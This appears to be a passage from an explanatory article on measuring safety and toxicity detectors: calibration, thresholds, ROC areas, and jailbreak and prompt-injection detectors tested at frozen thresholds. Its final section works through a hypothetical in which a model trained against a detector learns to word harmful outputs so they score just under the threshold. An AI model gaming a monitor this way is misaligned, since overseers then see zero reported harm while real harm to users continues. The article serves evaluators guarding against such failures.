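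The Perspective API's scores were also hard to interpret before any retraining. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised them against data in which half of the texts were toxic. Suppose a score of 0.7, a cut that researchers have used, really meant a 70% chance of toxicity in such data. On a forum where 2% of comments are toxic, the odds would be (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.02 / 0.98) = 0.048, a chance of less than 5%. A comment there would need a score of 0.98 to have an even chance of being toxic. (This assumes that toxic and harmless comments on the forum otherwise resemble those in the balanced data.)

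A better threshold would not always have been enough. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets from the US Congress in which the service's F1 for detecting incivility did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold.

### Calibrated scores and opposite errors

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the event happens, so that the event occurs in 70% of cases scoring 0.7. Calibration error measures the mismatch. A common version sorts a model's decisions into bins by stated confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct decisions, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size.

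Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, measured calibration error for language models acting as content moderators. The benchmark draws 198 to 200 items, about half of them harmful, from each of seven existing safety benchmarks, and the model decides whether to flag each item. Hu tested six general-purpose models and four guards, which are models trained specifically for moderation. Hu derived each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to its two possible answers.

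All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items, measured the calibration error on the other half, and repeated this for 20 random splits. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. No decision changed, because the models flagged posts at a threshold of 0.5. Decisions would have changed a lot on a platform that blocked posts only above 0.9, because at a temperature of 9, a post passes that threshold only if the model's original odds were above 9⁹, or about 387 million to one.

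The temperature also did not correct the models' errors, which went in opposite directions. The table gives the results for three of the models, with the Peirce score (hit rate minus false-alarm rate) and the flag rate calculated from Hu's figures.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Peirce score | Flag rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.848 | 0.077 | 0.075 | 0.89 | 0.368 |
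| Gemma-2-9B | 0.272 | 0.075 | 0.653 | 0.60 | 0.168 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.098 | 0.541 | 0.361 | 0.28 | 0.127 |

Llama flagged 85% of the harmless items, so its decisions were only slightly better than flagging at random. OLMo missed 54% of the harmful items, although it had the lowest calibration error of these three models. Adding a constant to a model's log-odds would move its effective threshold and trade one kind of error for the other. How good that trade would be depends on how well the model ranks harmful items above harmless ones, which can't be determined from its error rates at one threshold.

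Even the layout of the question can move the effective threshold. Hu tested four models on three of the benchmarks, swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". The main direction of error reversed in four of the twelve model-benchmark pairs, all involving Gemma or OLMo.

All four guards had lower average false-alarm rates than the 33% average for the general-purpose models, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses probably reflect a narrower definition of harm, and lowering the threshold would be the wrong way to fix them.

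Good calibration also doesn't guarantee skill. *Solar Heliospherical Analysis…* (*SHAPE*, 2026) describes a neural network that forecasts solar flares. The network's reported calibration error is only 0.023, but its Heidke score was 0.335, compared with 0.353 for a persistence forecast. The 95% interval for the network's score, 0.301 to 0.364, includes the persistence score, so the test doesn't show that the network was worse than persistence, but it gives no sign that it was better.

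### What the area under a curve leaves open

The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen event scores higher than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting as half. This area and the area under the precision-recall curve depend only on the order of the scores, so squaring or temperature scaling doesn't change them. Both are therefore useful for comparing versions of a detector whose scales differ. An area well above chance (0.5 for the ROC curve and the base rate s for the precision-recall curve) shows that the scores contain information about the event.

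The areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves don't show how a detector performs at the threshold someone will use. If a service can tolerate a false-alarm rate of 1%, only the leftmost hundredth of the ROC curve matters. A detector that caught nothing at false-alarm rates below 5% and everything above that would have an area of 0.95 but be useless to this service. The area under the precision-recall curve gives more weight to the highest scores, but it depends on the base rate.

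Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found gaps of this kind when they tested four jailbreak detectors that read a language model's internal activity, using four language models and twelve families of attack. In one test, they set the threshold to flag about 5% of harmless prompts from real users. For one attack family on Llama-3, a detector called MTK had an area under the ROC curve of 0.918 but caught only 0.2% of the attacks, while flagging 3.2% of the harmless prompts. Flagging prompts at random at the same 3.2% rate would have caught 3.2% of the attacks, so MTK did worse than chance on that family at this threshold.

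On Llama-2, MTK had an area of 0.942 for the same family. It caught 11% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%, so most of the attacks scored just below the stricter threshold, much as in the imaginary detector with an area of 0.95. A detection rate at one strict limit can therefore also mislead, because a slightly different limit might give a very different rate. Reporting a short stretch of the ROC curve around the limit would show this.

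In 11 of the 16 combinations of detector and model, at least one family of 50 or more attacks had an area of at least 0.85 but a detection rate below 20%. With a limit of 1%, none of the four detectors averaged more than 41.6% detection across the families on any model, although average areas reached 0.962.

A detector with a larger area can still catch fewer attacks at a strict limit. Tehabsim and colleagues included a simple baseline that measures how improbable a prompt's wording is. On Llama-2 its average area was 0.574, compared with 0.935 for MTK, but at the 1% limit it caught 17.1% of attacks and MTK caught 12.5%. At the 5% limit MTK caught 57.0% and the baseline caught 25.2%.

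### Three ways to match two detectors

An evaluator comparing two detectors, or two versions of one, can set their thresholds so that both flag the same fraction of examples or have the same false-alarm rate on benign data. Another option is to choose each threshold on separate calibration data and keep it fixed during the test. If both used the same numerical threshold, the comparison would reflect differences in their score scales as well as in their ability.

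These rules can give different results. Suppose detectors A and B score the same 1,000 cases, of which 100 are events. Under the frozen rule, the evaluator sets each detector's threshold so that it flags 1% of an older set of benign cases.

| Matching rule | A: hits | A: false alarms | B: hits | B: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate of 10% | 60 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| False-alarm rate of 1% | 45 | 9 | 35 | 9 |
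| Frozen thresholds | 45 | 9 | 78 | 45 |

B is better than A when both flag 10% of cases but worse when both have a false-alarm rate of 1%, because their ROC curves cross between those two operating points. With frozen thresholds, A's false-alarm rate stays at the intended level, but B's rises to 5% because B gives the new benign cases higher scores than the old ones. B then has 33 more hits and 36 more false alarms than A, so it is the better choice if a miss is more than about 1.1 times as bad as a false alarm.

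Matching flag rates suits a team that can review a fixed number of cases. The thresholds can be set without labels, and both detectors get the same chance level and skill ceiling on every metric covered so far that depends only on the four counts. But the result depends on the base rate of the test cases. The method also can't be applied directly to flag-count safety rates, because adjusting τ until two models had the same flag rate would give them the same safe rate. To compare two versions of a judge, the evaluator can instead set their thresholds so that both flag the same share of a fixed archive of outputs, then apply those thresholds to new outputs.

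Matching false-alarm rates requires benign cases but no examples of the event, so it is practical when events are rare. The thresholds depend on which benign cases the evaluator picks, but not on the base rate.

Frozen thresholds come closest to real use, where the operator sets the threshold before the cases arrive. They test both how well the detector ranks cases and whether its score scale stays stable. When a detector does badly, the evaluator needs more evidence to tell whether the ranking or the scale is at fault.

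When both comparisons use the old version's current setting as the reference and the same test cases, matching on flag rate and matching on false-alarm rate always favour the same version. If the new version has more hits among the same number of flags, it has fewer false alarms, and lowering its threshold until it has as many false alarms as the old version can only add hits. The two rules can disagree in the table because they use different reference points there.

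Tehabsim and colleagues' results include a real disagreement. They first set thresholds to flag 5% of 200 curated benign prompts and applied them to prompts from real users. They then reset the thresholds using a separate set of real-user prompts. The figures below are for MTK and another detector, GradSafe, on Llama-2.

| Threshold set on | MTK: detected | MTK: false-alarm rate | GradSafe: detected | GradSafe: false-alarm rate |
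|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated prompts | 96.5% | 23.6% | 77.5% | 7.8% |
| Real-user prompts | 57.0% | 5.4% | 69.7% | 4.4% |

With the curated threshold, MTK appears to detect far more than GradSafe, but it flags nearly a quarter of real users' harmless prompts. When the false-alarm rates are similar, GradSafe detects more. Across the four language models, MTK's false-alarm rate on real-user prompts ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, compared with the intended 5%. A threshold calibrated on only 200 prompts can miss its target by chance, but Tehabsim and colleagues estimate that chance could plausibly raise the rate only to about 9%.

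### Prompt-injection detectors at frozen thresholds

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, used frozen thresholds to test detectors of prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a language model reads). Biswas set each threshold at the 99th percentile of the detector's scores on 399 ordinary prompts, for a false-alarm rate of 1%. The thresholds for three published detectors were 0.028, 0.004 and 0.021. Anyone who assumed 0.5 was the natural threshold would have run all three at much stricter settings.

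Biswas also tested a general-purpose language model as a judge and set its threshold the same way. The table compares results on the original kind of prompt with results on documents containing an instruction that changes the model's task.

| Detector | Test | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | Original prompts | 0.548 | 0.010 | 0.882 |
| ProtectAI-v2 | Documents | 0.693 | 0.397 | 0.424 |
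| Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | Original prompts | 0.532 | 0.010 | 0.942 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | Documents | 0.693 | 0.145 | 0.625 |
| Language-model judge | Original prompts | 0.312 | 0.010 | 0.960 |
| Language-model judge | Documents | 0.805 | 0.001 | 0.909 |

A miss rate at a frozen threshold is of little use without the false-alarm rate on the same kind of data. The first two detectors, ProtectAI-v2 and Prompt-Guard-2, have the same miss rate on documents because both flagged 31% of the attacks. But ProtectAI-v2 also flagged 40% of the harmless documents, which is worse than random flagging, while Prompt-Guard-2 flagged only 14.5% of them.

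The judge missed the most attacks, yet its area under the curve was 0.909. Biswas concludes that its ranking is intact and that only the frozen threshold is wrong. The false-alarm rate partly supports this, since it was 0.1% rather than the intended 1%. But an area of 0.909 doesn't guarantee that a threshold with 1% false alarms would catch many more attacks. The area would be the same if the hit rate stayed at 19.5% until the false-alarm rate reached about 11%, then jumped to 100%. Measuring the hit rate at 1% false alarms on these documents would show how many more attacks the judge could catch.

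Biswas also reports the detectors' confidence when they missed an attack, defined as one minus the average score of the missed attacks. It was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every test with enough misses to measure it. But a missed attack must score below the threshold, so a threshold of 0.004 keeps this figure above 0.996. Even the highest threshold among the three published detectors, 0.028, keeps it above 0.972. Much of the apparent confidence therefore comes from where the threshold sits on a compressed scale.

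The calibration results need a similar check. On documents with harmful injected content, Prompt-Guard-2 had a calibration error of 0.062 over all cases and 0.907 over the attacks alone. Biswas rightly warns that the overall figure is misleading about the danger because harmless documents dominate it. The test had 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so a detector that scored every case at zero would have an overall error of 60 / 838, or 0.072, which is almost as low as Prompt-Guard-2's. But a high error on attacks alone doesn't prove miscalibration. If a detector gave every case the base rate of 0.072, its calibration would be perfect overall and its error on attacks would be 0.928. That detector couldn't tell attacks from harmless documents, and its hit and false-alarm rates would show this more directly.

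### Training a detector on the metric itself

Developers usually train a classifier with cross-entropy, a loss that rewards accurate probabilities, and choose the threshold τ afterwards on separate labelled data. They can't normally train on F1 or the Peirce score directly, because the number of hits changes only when a score crosses τ. Small changes to the scores usually leave these metrics unchanged, so the gradient is usually zero and training can't use it to improve the classifier.

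In *Score-Oriented Loss (SOL) Functions*, Marchetti, Guastavino and colleagues (2021) solve this by treating the threshold τ as a random variable during training. The developer chooses a probability distribution for τ, and a case with score p counts as flagged by a fraction equal to the probability that τ is below p. Adding up these fractions gives the expected numbers of hits, misses, false alarms and correct negatives, which all vary smoothly with the scores. The loss is the negative of the chosen metric, calculated from these expected counts.

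For example, suppose two events score 0.9 and 0.6 and two non-events score 0.4 and 0.1. If τ is uniform between 0 and 1, each case is flagged with probability equal to its score. The expected hit rate is (0.9 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.75, the expected false-alarm rate is (0.4 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.25, and the loss based on the Peirce score is −0.50. Training can still lower the loss by raising the events' scores or lowering the non-events' scores. If τ is instead uniform between 0.4 and 0.6, both events are always flagged and the non-events never are, so the loss is already at its minimum of −1.

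The distribution therefore influences where the best threshold lies. In *Multiclass threshold-based classification*, Marchetti, Legnaro and Guastavino (2025) explain that the best threshold is very likely to be where the distribution is concentrated, so the developer may not need to search for it separately. They add that the loss equals the negative of the expected metric only if the metric is linear in the counts. This holds for accuracy and, with a fixed base rate, for the Peirce score, but is an approximation for F1.

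Averaging over thresholds is another way to evaluate a classifier. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) shows that with a uniformly random threshold, the expected loss equals the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between each score and its label of 0 or 1. In the example this is (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.25. Unlike the area under the ROC curve, this average changes when the scores are squared, so a measure that doesn't rely on a single threshold can still depend on the scale of the scores.

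The scores of a detector trained this way depend on the metric used in its loss. *Operational solar flare forecasting via video-based deep learning* (2022) uses the Peirce score with a uniform threshold. A warning raises the expected Peirce score whenever the event is more likely than its base rate s, so the ideal output under this loss is 1 for any case with a probability above s and 0 for any case below it. The scores are therefore not probabilities, and a cut of 0.5 separates cases where the event is more likely than usual from the rest.

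For rare events, this can cause many false alarms. *Verification of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center solar flare forecast (1998-2024)* (2025) criticises flare-forecasting papers that report Peirce scores above 0.8 without noting that most of their warnings are false. In its data, the strongest class of flare occurs on about 2.6% of days. At that frequency, a forecaster with a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10 would have a Peirce score of 0.85, but about four out of five warnings would be wrong.

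Evidence that score-oriented losses improve detection is mixed. *Weighted Score-Oriented Losses for Temporally Localized Event Prediction* (2026) compares them with cross-entropy using the same network and data. On SKAB, a dataset of industrial sensor readings, the score-oriented loss did substantially better, and giving more weight to well-timed warnings added a smaller gain. On Exathlon, another dataset, both losses improved the ranking metrics but not the chosen event metric.

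### Training a model against the detector

A developer can also use a detector's score to train the system that the detector evaluates. The threshold then affects how the system behaves as well as how evaluators count its outputs.

In the opening example, the detector at τ = 0.3 flags 90 of the 100 harmful outputs and 180 harmless ones. Deleting everything flagged would leave 730 outputs, 10 of them harmful. The detector would then report no harm, while the true rate would have fallen from 10% to 1.4%.

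Suppose the developer keeps every output but penalises the model in training for any output that scores above 0.3. An output that scores 0.29 gets no penalty, so training doesn't push scores any lower. Perhaps half of the 90 flagged harmful outputs become harmless, while the other 45 stay harmful but are worded so that they score just under the threshold. If the false alarms also drop below it, the detector flags nothing. The reported harm rate falls from 27% to zero, but the true rate falls only from 10% to 5.5%. The hit rate falls from 0.90 to 0 even though the detector and τ haven't changed, because it also depends on which outputs are being scored.

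Correcting the flag rate with the old error rates doesn't help. With H = 0.90, F = 0.20 and no flags, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives (0 − 0.20) / 0.70, or −29%. A negative rate is impossible, so it is at least clear that the old error rates no longer apply. If training had stopped when the flag rate reached 22%, the formula would have given a plausible 3%, whatever the true rate was.

An evaluator can look for a cluster of scores just below the 0.3 threshold and have people label a sample from it. Penalising the score itself, rather than crossing the threshold, would avoid the cluster. But the model could still learn wording that lowers the score without reducing the harm, and the scores would then show no gap or peak to reveal it. Human labels on outputs from the newly trained model are more reliable.

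The Perspective API shows how this dependence can develop across a field. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used it to filter training data, and some researchers also used its scores as training labels or to grade the resulting models. The service tended to overrate the toxicity of African-American English and of texts about gay and transgender people, so filtering with it removed more of those texts, and grading with it could not reveal the loss. Hartmann and colleagues base their account of this loop on qualitative evidence and a literature search, so they don't estimate how much it distorted published results.

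They recommend keeping the measuring tool separate from what it evaluates. A second detector is a weaker safeguard if it was trained on the same labels as the first. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to the Perspective API, was trained on data from Jigsaw's competitions and inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity.
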